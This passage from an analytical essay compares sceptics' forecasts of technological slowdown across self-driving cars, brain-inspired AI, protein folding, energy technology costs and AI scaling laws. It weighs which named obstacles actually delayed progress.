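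In California alone, passengers took 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But Hubbard also found that rides over the whole summer quarter fell by 3% from the spring, during a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, using energy and needing remote help but earning no fares.

The safety record is strong. Waymo calculates that up to June 2026 its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, where average human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 95% reduction, and Waymo puts the reduction in all injury crashes at 82%. These are the company's own calculations, but they rest on crash reports it must file with the federal government, and an earlier version covering 56 million miles passed peer review. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So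 Good* reports that this earlier study found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, where drivers make Levy and Murnane's left turn.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its cars are involved in no more deaths per mile than human-driven cars. It has almost reached RAND's benchmark of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but RAND's benchmark counts every death regardless of fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

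Quartz (2026) notes that the data cover only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so they can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. The company has recalled its software several times, including in February 2024 after the two collisions with the towed pickup and in December 2025 after cars drove past stopped school buses. School buses are common, so not all of the remaining faults involve rare situations. Denver, where heavy snow is normal, is now in its first winter with the public service.

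### City taxis and cars that drive anywhere

Promoters of driverless taxis in mapped parts of cities were about five years too early. GM promised a large service in big cities for 2019, but Waymo did not open to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. The sceptics' record is mixed. Levy and Murnane were wrong to treat driving in traffic as something computers could not do, and Brooks was wrong about driverless taxis stopping anywhere. Allyn-Feuer's forecast that driverless cars would not be close to the market by 2021 was right for cars sold to consumers, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides near Phoenix in 2020.

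Some sceptics also concluded too soon that they had been right. After regulators took Cruise's cars off the road, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) suggested that doubters might feel "ultimately validated". Waymo was still running at the time, and its busiest years came later.

Promoters have missed every date they set for cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person can, and the sceptics are right so far. No company claims to have built such a car. A longer-range forecast could still come true. About three years after Google's announcement, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the Press Herald that driving jobs would disappear within 25 years, a period that ends in the late 2030s.

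Sceptics who said the long tail of rare driving situations would delay self-driving cars were right about the reason. The companies had plenty of money, and Arizona let them test with few restrictions, so neither funding nor regulation explains most of the delay. But the sceptics missed that a company could sell rides before its cars could handle every situation, by limiting them to chosen streets and keeping people on call.

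## Does nature's complexity tell us how hard a machine will be to build?

Sceptics about human-level AI have often argued that engineers will need a very long time to match anything as intricate as the brain, whereas sceptics about self-driving cars could point to events on real roads that would defeat the software.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a well-known version of this argument in their October 2011 essay "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity" by about 2045, when machines will be so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what follows. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides.

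### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough. Someone would also have to write far more capable software, which would require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They wrote that researchers were "just scraping the surface" of that understanding.

Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to revise their earlier ideas. Evolution and experience have shaped each circuit in the brain individually, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer's memory. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves said that the brake would release one day, since the brain is finite, but not in the foreseeable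 future.

This is a fair description of some sciences. Geneticists read the genome on schedule and then found thousands of tiny effects where they had hoped for a few large ones. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already drawn the contrast, saying that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first, whereas in brain science each gain makes the next one harder. (In fact the last tenth was harder, and took until 2022.)

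The argument is weaker as a forecast about machines. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks it into steps and identifies three ways to get the software, by understanding the brain, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. The conclusion follows only if all three are slow. Allen and Greaves said the complexity brake applies to AI research too, but they gave little evidence for it. AI Impacts adds that, without comparable measures of progress, nobody can tell whether a slow field with far to go will miss a particular date.

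The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without simulating a bird. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. That is true, but it does not tell us how hard an aeroplane is to build.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered a week later. He compared technological trends to the gas laws, which hold even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, he argued that engineers move to another and the trend continues. But his trends were in the price and performance of hardware, and Allen and Greaves were asking about software.

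Kurzweil also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. Each of the genome's three billion bases is one of four kinds, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. He estimated that the brain's share, without repetition, is tens of millions of bytes. A separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, that learning must supply the rest, and that AI systems can learn too.

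The biologist PZ Myers had rejected this reasoning the year before in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), because a genome produces a brain only through the interactions of proteins, cells and their surroundings. He also complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for any date except exponential growth. Kurzweil is right that the genome limits how long the inherited instructions can be, but short instructions can still be very hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can take centuries to guess.

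Kurzweil's best point was that much of AI had advanced without real insight into how the brain does the same things. This has remained true, as engineers built the networks that translate and play Go without first explaining how people do either. Allen and Greaves's forecast runs to 2045, so it is too early to judge their timing, but their claim that capable software must wait for a deep understanding of cognition has held up poorly.

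### Why evolved things look complicated

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, attacked the whole class of arguments from the brain's complexity. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, reasons as follows:

1. Evolution tends to produce intricate designs even where a simple one would do.
2. The brain would therefore look intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could match it.
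3. Since we would see an intricate brain whether human-level AI is easy or hard to build, its intricacy is almost no evidence either way. In other words, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Kokotajlo supports the first step by listing pressures on evolution that engineers don't face. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution favours clever shortcuts over size. Animals can't spend ten times as long learning, because predators would eat them first, so they inherit instincts. Some of the brain's structure may also exist to make people want food and children, without adding to their intelligence.

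Kokotajlo's main example is flight. People in the 1890s could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, including how they soared for miles without flapping. Kokotajlo guessed that the date of the first aeroplane depended on how much power engines produced for their weight, not on solving these mysteries. A research assistant then collected figures for historical engines, which showed steady improvement. The Wrights flew at about the time that engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade.

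Extra power helps because it lets designers be wasteful. Kokotajlo thinks larger networks and longer training help AI in the same way, by making a workable design easier to find. He does not claim that size can make a bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

### A test for sounder arguments

Kokotajlo accepts that some feature of the brain could still delay transformative AI. A critic who names one has to show that AI needs it and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they reach the key quantities, which for AI he takes to be network size and amount of training. Flapping wings fail the first condition because aircraft can fly without them. Aircraft do need flight control, but it fails the second condition because the Wrights solved it within a few years.

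Bar-Hillel's argument about translation also fails the second condition, because programs picked up the necessary knowledge of the world fairly soon after engineers had enough text and computing power.

Kokotajlo's worked example is that people learn from far less data than AI does. This fact alone doesn't show that AI will be hard to build. A better argument is that work such as running a company offers few examples to learn from, so an AI that needs many would acquire its skills only after they were out of date. The argument also assumes that researchers have failed for decades to close the gap, and that larger networks learn from less data but would still need more than people do even if they were several hundred times larger. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but had not checked its premises.

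One of these arguments soon looked weaker. In late 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat a human tester's score on the typical game. Atari games are much simpler than running a company, so this result does not settle the question, but it shows that decades of failure did not reliably predict what would happen the next year.

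### Is flight a fair comparison?

Fusion also has a natural example, the sun, and its key quantities are as simple as those of flight: temperature, density and confinement time. Reaching them turned out to be the hard part because hot plasma kept escaping, though someone reasoning from flight in 1955 might have expected stronger magnets to be enough. No power station has followed in the four years since a laser experiment first achieved scientific gain, so reaching these quantities was not enough either.

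Fusion is consistent with Kokotajlo's test, because a reactor needs a well-confined plasma and physicists could not get one quickly. It is a stronger objection to using flight as a precedent. Engine makers were already improving their products for cars and boats, so an aeroplane designer could watch the key quantity rise, whereas hardly anyone outside fusion research needed a plasma at 100 million degrees.

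Some critics object that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence only once. This suggests that intelligence is harder to evolve than flight. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to engineer, because engineers have built radios and jet engines, which evolution never produced. The count is also hard to interpret, because only a species with human-level intelligence could make it.

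Flight is also a single case, and other attempts to match nature have had mixed results. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia using great heat and pressure. Bacteria do this at ordinary temperatures with an enzyme whose structure chemists didn't work out until more than eighty years later. The heart is only a pump, but replacing it has proved difficult. The American government began a programme in 1964 to have an artificial heart ready by 1970, but surgeons still use artificial hearts mainly to keep patients alive until a transplant. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and asks for a survey of such cases.

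Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip to show how easy flight becomes with very powerful engines. It wrongly claims that a low centre of gravity would keep the craft steady as it hovers. The rotors are fixed to the body, so when the body tilts, their thrust tilts with it and nothing pulls the craft upright. In a later note, Kokotajlo stands by his main argument but says that the embarrassment made him take more seriously the idea that AI lacks important insights.

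Control was also an obstacle for the pioneers of flight. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after losing control of his glider. Power alone was not enough. In late 1903, Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River twice, although its engine had about four times the power of the Wrights' for a similar weight.

### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists have known since the 1960s that the sequence usually fixes the shape, but they could not work out the shape from the sequence. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. A protein trying ten trillion of them a second would need around 10<sup>27</sup> years to try them all, yet many real proteins fold in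 less than a second.

DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of folded proteins before scientists fully understood how proteins fold. Its second version, from 2020, is a neural network trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. For a new protein, it compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures to predict the position of every atom.

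In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that were not yet public, DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold's median was 87, compared with about 40 for the best teams in 2016. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

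AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape but does not explain the order in which the parts fold, how long they take or why some proteins misfold and cause disease. It is also less reliable for proteins that switch between shapes, and parts of many proteins have no fixed shape to predict. Carlos Outeiral and colleagues (2022) examined seven structure-prediction programs and found that the steps the programs took to reach an answer revealed less about real folding than simple facts such as the length of the protein chain.

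A forecast that prediction would take a long time because it needed a theory of folding would therefore have been right about the delay, though not about the reason. About half a century passed before prediction worked without such a theory. The method that worked also depended on decades of laboratory measurements, much as machine translation depended on text that people had already written.

### When difficulty rises steeply

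The writer Ramez Naam used protein folding to argue that AI could not improve itself explosively. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (√2 ≈ 1.41). The next gain would be only 19% (√1.41 ≈ 1.19), and so on. The gains multiply to 2<sup>1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …</sup> = 2, so the AI's intelligence would level off at twice its starting level.

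Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the ceiling comes from assuming a fixed supply of computing power. Each step takes more computing power as difficulty rises, but an AI or its owners can buy more computers for as long as they can afford them.

Engineers can also make a hard problem easier by accepting an answer that is nearly right. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which can become explosively harder as the list grows. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

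Small gains can also matter a lot. Branwen calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. Steeply rising difficulty therefore does not by itself stop progress, though progress may still be slow.

### Moravec's paradox

One kind of reasoning from nature has a better record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec explained his paradox, that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines. Evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, he argued, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People are therefore much better at catching a ball than at algebra, and algebra feels harder to them.

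This argument is compatible with Kokotajlo's because it doesn't treat the brain's intricacy as a sign that AI is far off. It ranks tasks by how good people are at them, which affects how much a machine has to do to reach human level. An aeroplane can carry passengers without being able to land on a branch, but a robot meant to replace a plumber has to match a plumber's manual skill.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) uses Moravec's paradox to forecast the order in which AI will master tasks. Machines should reach human level first on tasks where they have plenty of data and evolution has given people less of an advantage. Erdil therefore expected AI to master scientific reasoning before physical work, although an influential 2023 study had treated scientific skill as protecting a job from language models. Forecasters who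 start from what AI can already do tend to miss the abilities it gains later. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

Progress in mathematics has fit the paradox. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since solved famous problems that had been open for decades. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, had argued in a passage Branwen quotes that mathematicians at the frontier will always have work, because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. Branwen replies that Go is hard in the same formal sense, and machines already win at it.

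Myhrvold also said that machines would find it nearly impossible to run over rough terrain for the foreseeable future, as the paradox would suggest. But in 2022 a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich completed a mountain hike in about the time recommended for people. It had learned to walk in simulation, where practice is easy to get. Computers also became good at recognising objects in photographs years before they became good at mathematics, although sight evolved much earlier. Erdil's point about data helps to explain both exceptions, but it means that we can't rank how hard skills will be for machines by age alone.

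Robots have had more trouble with their hands. Erdil wrote in March 2025 that AI systems performed very poorly at robotics in general. The following month the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though the company said the robot still made many mistakes. In September 2025 Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from videos of people working, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and nobody has a large record of what they detect.

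Brooks's argument is better than a general appeal to the hand's complexity, because he identifies what is missing and explains why more video would not supply it. His argument arguably meets Kokotajlo's second condition. It is less likely to meet the first, since a robot might do a lot of useful work with cameras and a simple gripper.

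## In which cases did the predicted slowdown come?

Genomics had three targets and driving had two, so the five cases give eight outcomes.

| Target and sceptic | Sceptic's obstacle | Timing verdict | Reason verdict | Fate of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Nobody can write out the knowledge a translator needs | Right about a long delay, wrong about "never" | Right that translation needs the knowledge | Bypassed: programs learned it from text |
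| Fusion power (Teller, 1958) | Neutron damage, remote maintenance, cost | Right: no economic power by 2000 | Partly right: plasma physics caused most of the delay | Still stands |
| Reading the genome (early opponents) | The technology did not exist | Wrong | Real obstacle, but the planners had allowed for it | Overcome |
| Explaining traits (Lewontin, 1992) | What a gene does depends on its context | Mostly right so far | Partly right: missed the thousands of tiny effects | Still stands |
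| Curing diseases (Lewontin, 1992) | No clear path from sequence to treatment | Right for about 20 years | Partly right: missed the problem of delivery | Bypassed for some diseases |
| Go (Hut and Fotland, 1997) | Weak programs (Hut); need for humanlike play (Fotland) | Hut about 80 years too late; Fotland gave no date | Hut weak; Fotland partly right | Bypassed: programs learned to judge positions |
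| Driverless city taxis (Allyn-Feuer, 2016) | Long tail of rare situations | Mixed: most promoters were too early, but rides were on sale near Phoenix in 2020 | Right | Bypassed: chosen streets, staff on call |
| Cars that drive anywhere (various sceptics) | Long tail of rare situations | Right so far | Right | Still stands |

Promoters predicted dates that were too early for most of these targets. The exceptions are sequencing the genome, which was finished ahead of schedule, and Go, for which pessimists made the best-known predictions.

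### Feedback and mistakes

Cheap, fast feedback may explain why the predicted slowdown came in some fields and not in others. Go programmers and sequencing centres got results within a day, while fusion researchers and drug developers waited years.

Translation counts against this explanation. In the 1950s anyone who knew both languages could see at once that a program had made a mistake, but seeing the mistakes didn't teach researchers how to fix them, and good systems were still half a century away. Driving is a mixed case. An hour on the road is enough to tell whether a car can stay in its lane, but a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can tell how often it kills someone.

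Mistakes also do far more harm in some fields than in others. A lost game of Go harms nobody, whereas a driving error or a badly designed virus can kill. Cruise and gene therapy each suffered a setback after a single accident. Fusion is the clearest counterexample, because it is still the slowest of the five fields even though an experimental plasma can escape thousands of times without hurting anyone. Engineers can sometimes make errors tolerable. Sequencing machines misread some bases, so laboratories read each stretch several times and compared the results.

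### Computation, machines and money

Computation and data eventually made machine translation and computer Go work without the theories of meaning and good play that sceptics thought they would need. Computation and data have done less to explain traits such as height, and fusion researchers still have to build machines, however much computing power they have.

Whether computation can replace a missing insight seems to explain how an obstacle was overcome better than when. Laboratories finished reading the genome early, although no insight was missing. Computation did eventually replace the missing insight in machine translation, but translation still arrived late. This factor is also hard to judge in advance. Bar-Hillel considered machines that learn and dismissed them as too primitive, which they were at the time.

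Of the five, only fusion needs enormous machines, so size can't explain why translation, cures and self-driving cars were late. The evidence from a wider range of technologies is stronger. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates yearly improvement rates for 1,757 fields, from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network software. The fastest fields were mostly software. Singh and colleagues inferred these rates from how central each field's patents are in the patent citation network, a method that researchers had tested on only 30 technologies.

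*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) found that energy technologies made of small, cheap, numerous units tend to spread and improve faster. Size may matter mostly because it slows feedback, since an engineer with a better idea for a power station has to wait for someone to build the next one to try it.

Funding sped up some successes, notably in Go and genome sequencing. But a lack of it was not the main cause of any delay in the table, since NIF and the car companies were well funded and still late. Private investors have now moved into fusion as well. In *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) find that companies are specialising in niches such as magnets and lasers, and consider energy applications still highly unlikely.

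Regulation probably mattered most for cures, because a new drug needs years of trials before it can be sold. But trials also showed that some drugs, such as Pfizer's torcetrapib, did harm. Much of that time was therefore spent finding out whether the treatments worked.

### Did the sceptic name an obstacle?

Sceptics who named a specific obstacle mostly did better than those who argued that the task looked hard. Bar-Hillel, Teller and Lewontin identified what was missing, while Hut noted only that the programs of the day were weak.

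The early opponents of the genome project are an exception, because the planners had already allowed for the opponents' obstacle when they set their date. A specific obstacle also has to pass Kokotajlo's test, which Rutherford's objection to nuclear power would have failed.

### What five cases can establish

None of these six explanations fits every row, and even a perfect fit would mean little. Three rows concern genomics and two concern driving, so there are really only five cases. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with the outcomes and matches each case with the probability of a coin toss. It has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five cases and a 6 in 32 chance of matching at least four. If six such explanations are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them matches four or more cases is

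1 − (26/32)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 71%

People also proposed these explanations after they knew how the cases had turned out, and the cases are famous partly because of their outcomes. A single counterexample in the table can refute a claim such as "fast feedback is enough", but the table can't show that any of these factors causes delay or how much each one matters.

Choosing cases with famous promoters also leaves out technologies that succeeded with less publicity. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked. Only four had sales above $10 billion, compared with eight technologies that the magazine had not picked.

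### Parts that depend on one another

A formal model can at least give a reason why some technologies improve more slowly than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, treat a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. Inventors improve the design by trial and error:

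1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself. There are *d* of them.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of these *d* parts.
4. Keep the changes if the *d* parts together now cost less than before. Otherwise discard them.

In the long run, the total cost after *t* attempts is proportional to

*t*<sup>−1/(*γd*)</sup>

Here *d* is the design complexity, and *γ* is the difficulty of improving a single part. More exactly, the chance that a random draw costs less than a small amount *c* is proportional to *c*<sup>*γ*</sup>, so a higher *γ* makes cheap versions rarer.

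If *γ* = 1, every cost between zero and the starting cost is equally likely. When *d* = 1, a part that has fallen to a tenth of its starting cost has a one in ten chance of improving at each attempt. When *d* = 3 and all three parts have fallen to a tenth, each attempt has only about a one in 220 chance of lowering their combined cost. After 1,000 attempts, total cost has therefore fallen about a thousandfold if *d* = 1, but only about tenfold if *d* = 3. With *d* = 3, another tenfold fall would take a million attempts in total.

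These figures ignore a slow start, which lasts longer in a design with more parts. The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate, which depends only on the connections between them. With *γd* = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20%, which is close to what many industries have recorded for each doubling of production.

In a real design, some parts affect many more parts than others do. A highly connected part can become a bottleneck, because attempts to change it rarely succeed. As everything else gets cheaper, the bottleneck makes up more and more of the total cost. Costs then stay level for long periods and drop suddenly when somebody improves that part.

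The model assumes that inventors guess at random and learn nothing from science or earlier attempts. That makes it a poor guide to Go, where a network's parameters all affect one another but the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each one. The model also leaves out bypasses and keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas engineers often make progress by redesigning a system so that fewer parts depend on one another.

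The formula also counts attempts instead of years. A thousand attempts take less than three years at one a day but ten thousand years at one a decade. The formula describes how a technology that already works gets cheaper, so it can't predict when the first fusion power station will run. It is also difficult to test because, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge, *γ* is hard to measure separately and researchers have to use a proxy such as total production for the number of attempts.

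### How well do past trends predict costs?

Forecasters can also extend a trend without considering the causes of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Starting from a past year, they measured the average change in cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They compared more than 6,000 such forecasts with actual costs.

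Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to overestimate or underestimate progress. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to

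*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend itself. With *m* = 5, this gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, so the typical error is five times as large. Thirty years of data would cut the error of the ten-year forecast by about a third.

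This is a good reason to doubt a sceptic who says steady progress is about to stop but can't say what will stop it. It is weaker evidence that technologies rarely stall. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was therefore less likely to be in the test. Fusion power could not have been included because it has never been sold.

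### Complex and customised technologies

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed how quickly low-carbon technologies had become cheaper as production grew. To explain why the rates differ so much, they sorted the technologies by design complexity and by how much builders have to customise each one.

In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt offers a simple test of a technology's complexity, which is how many other parts have to change when one is replaced with a better one. A phone will accept a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Customisation is easier to judge. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland, whereas the design of a biomass power station depends on the fuel available locally.

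Nuclear power stations are complex and need adapting to each country's rules, and they did not become cheap quickly, unlike solar panels, which are simple and standardised. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains that engineers find it very hard to simulate a highly complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they have to learn from plants already in use. When the technology is customised, much of what they learn at one site may be useless at the next.

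A technology needs more than a simple design for its cost to fall dramatically. Schmidt points out that nobody would expect this of stone axes, because making one takes too few steps. A solar panel has few parts, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and factories found savings in many of them, for instance by slicing the silicon thinner.

Malhotra and Schmidt knew how cheap solar power had become when they drew up their classification, so its fit with solar proves little. A later check is more useful. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate the parts of three energy technologies for complexity and customisation, then converted the ratings into cost forecasts. The forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%, but these costs, too, were already public when the experts gave their ratings.

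The classification suggests that fusion power will stay expensive for longer than its supporters expect. *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, from the British engineering institution IET, reports that researchers at ETH Zurich, where Schmidt works, expect the cost of fusion plants to fall more slowly than earlier studies assumed. If they are right, this would strengthen Lidsky's 1983 argument that a working reactor might still find no buyers.

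### Solar power and the opposite mistake

Energy experts expected too little progress from solar power. The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated how much renewable capacity countries would build and overestimated what it would cost, according to *The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability*. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) finds that the large models behind climate policy also used to overestimate costs substantially, while forecasts that extended past trends did quite well.

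Farmer helped develop the trend method, so that verdict is not neutral, but the numbers support it. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The trend implied a price of about $0.30 by 2023, and the actual price was about $0.26. Farmer and Lafond had estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 recent climate-model scenarios with their own forecasts, and 85% of the scenarios gave a higher cost for solar power. Several even had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Much of the cost gap disappeared once the researchers corrected the scenarios' out-of-date starting prices. The models had not predicted an obstacle that then failed to appear.

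Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power, a complex, customised product, although the same profession had been too pessimistic about a simple, standardised one. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Moving all the forecasts in the same direction, whether later or earlier, would have corrected one error and made the other worse.

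In wind power, the difficulty appeared late. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines got cheaper partly by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. Installation and other site costs now make up a growing share of the total as turbines get cheaper, like the bottleneck in McNerney's model. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. They expect solar power, whose installation costs have fallen as fast as panel costs, to reach about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if the world builds it more slowly.

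## How have predictions that AI scaling would stall fared?

AI developers extend trends too. Before they spend heavily on a large language model, they train small ones and fit a scaling law, a formula that estimates how well a larger model will predict text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and arrived at the best-known version:

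*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants by fitting the formula to their results: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

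Increasing the number of parameters, *N*, tenfold cuts the term *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> to about 46% of its size (a factor of 10<sup>−0.34</sup>). Increasing the amount of text, *D*, tenfold cuts *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> to about 52%. The first row below is for DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
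| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so each row takes a hundred times as much as the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the fit and estimated *β* to be closer to 0.37, but returns still diminish with their figures.

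### From loss to abilities

The formula does not predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 cannot. Suppose a mathematical problem takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 37% of such problems, and one that does so 99.9% of the time solves 90%. A small, smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A model might also lower its loss by predicting rare names better, without learning anything about how to plan.

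AI abilities are also hard to measure on a consistent scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Without such a measure, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" may reflect the test more than the model.

### Why might scaling stall?

Developers might run out of text to train on. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, predicted that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and to train on the same text several times. It estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. The training data for the last row of the table would be almost half of that stock.

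Scaling could also stall for lack of money, chips or electricity. The computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing almost twelvefold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022) argued in *AI and Compute* that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made this pace unsustainable. They were right about the pace, which Epoch AI estimates later fell to four- to fivefold a year, but AI kept improving. Sevilla and colleagues (2024), also at Epoch AI, concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that power and chips would allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, if somebody was willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

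Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that even if developers can afford to continue, the gains might be too small to justify the cost. In an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much computation. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the gain is worth the money depends on what the model can do.

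Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that a language model's mistakes compound. If a model has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each token, its chance of producing *n* tokens without one is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the model can never correct one. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them is as reliable as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and corrects none.

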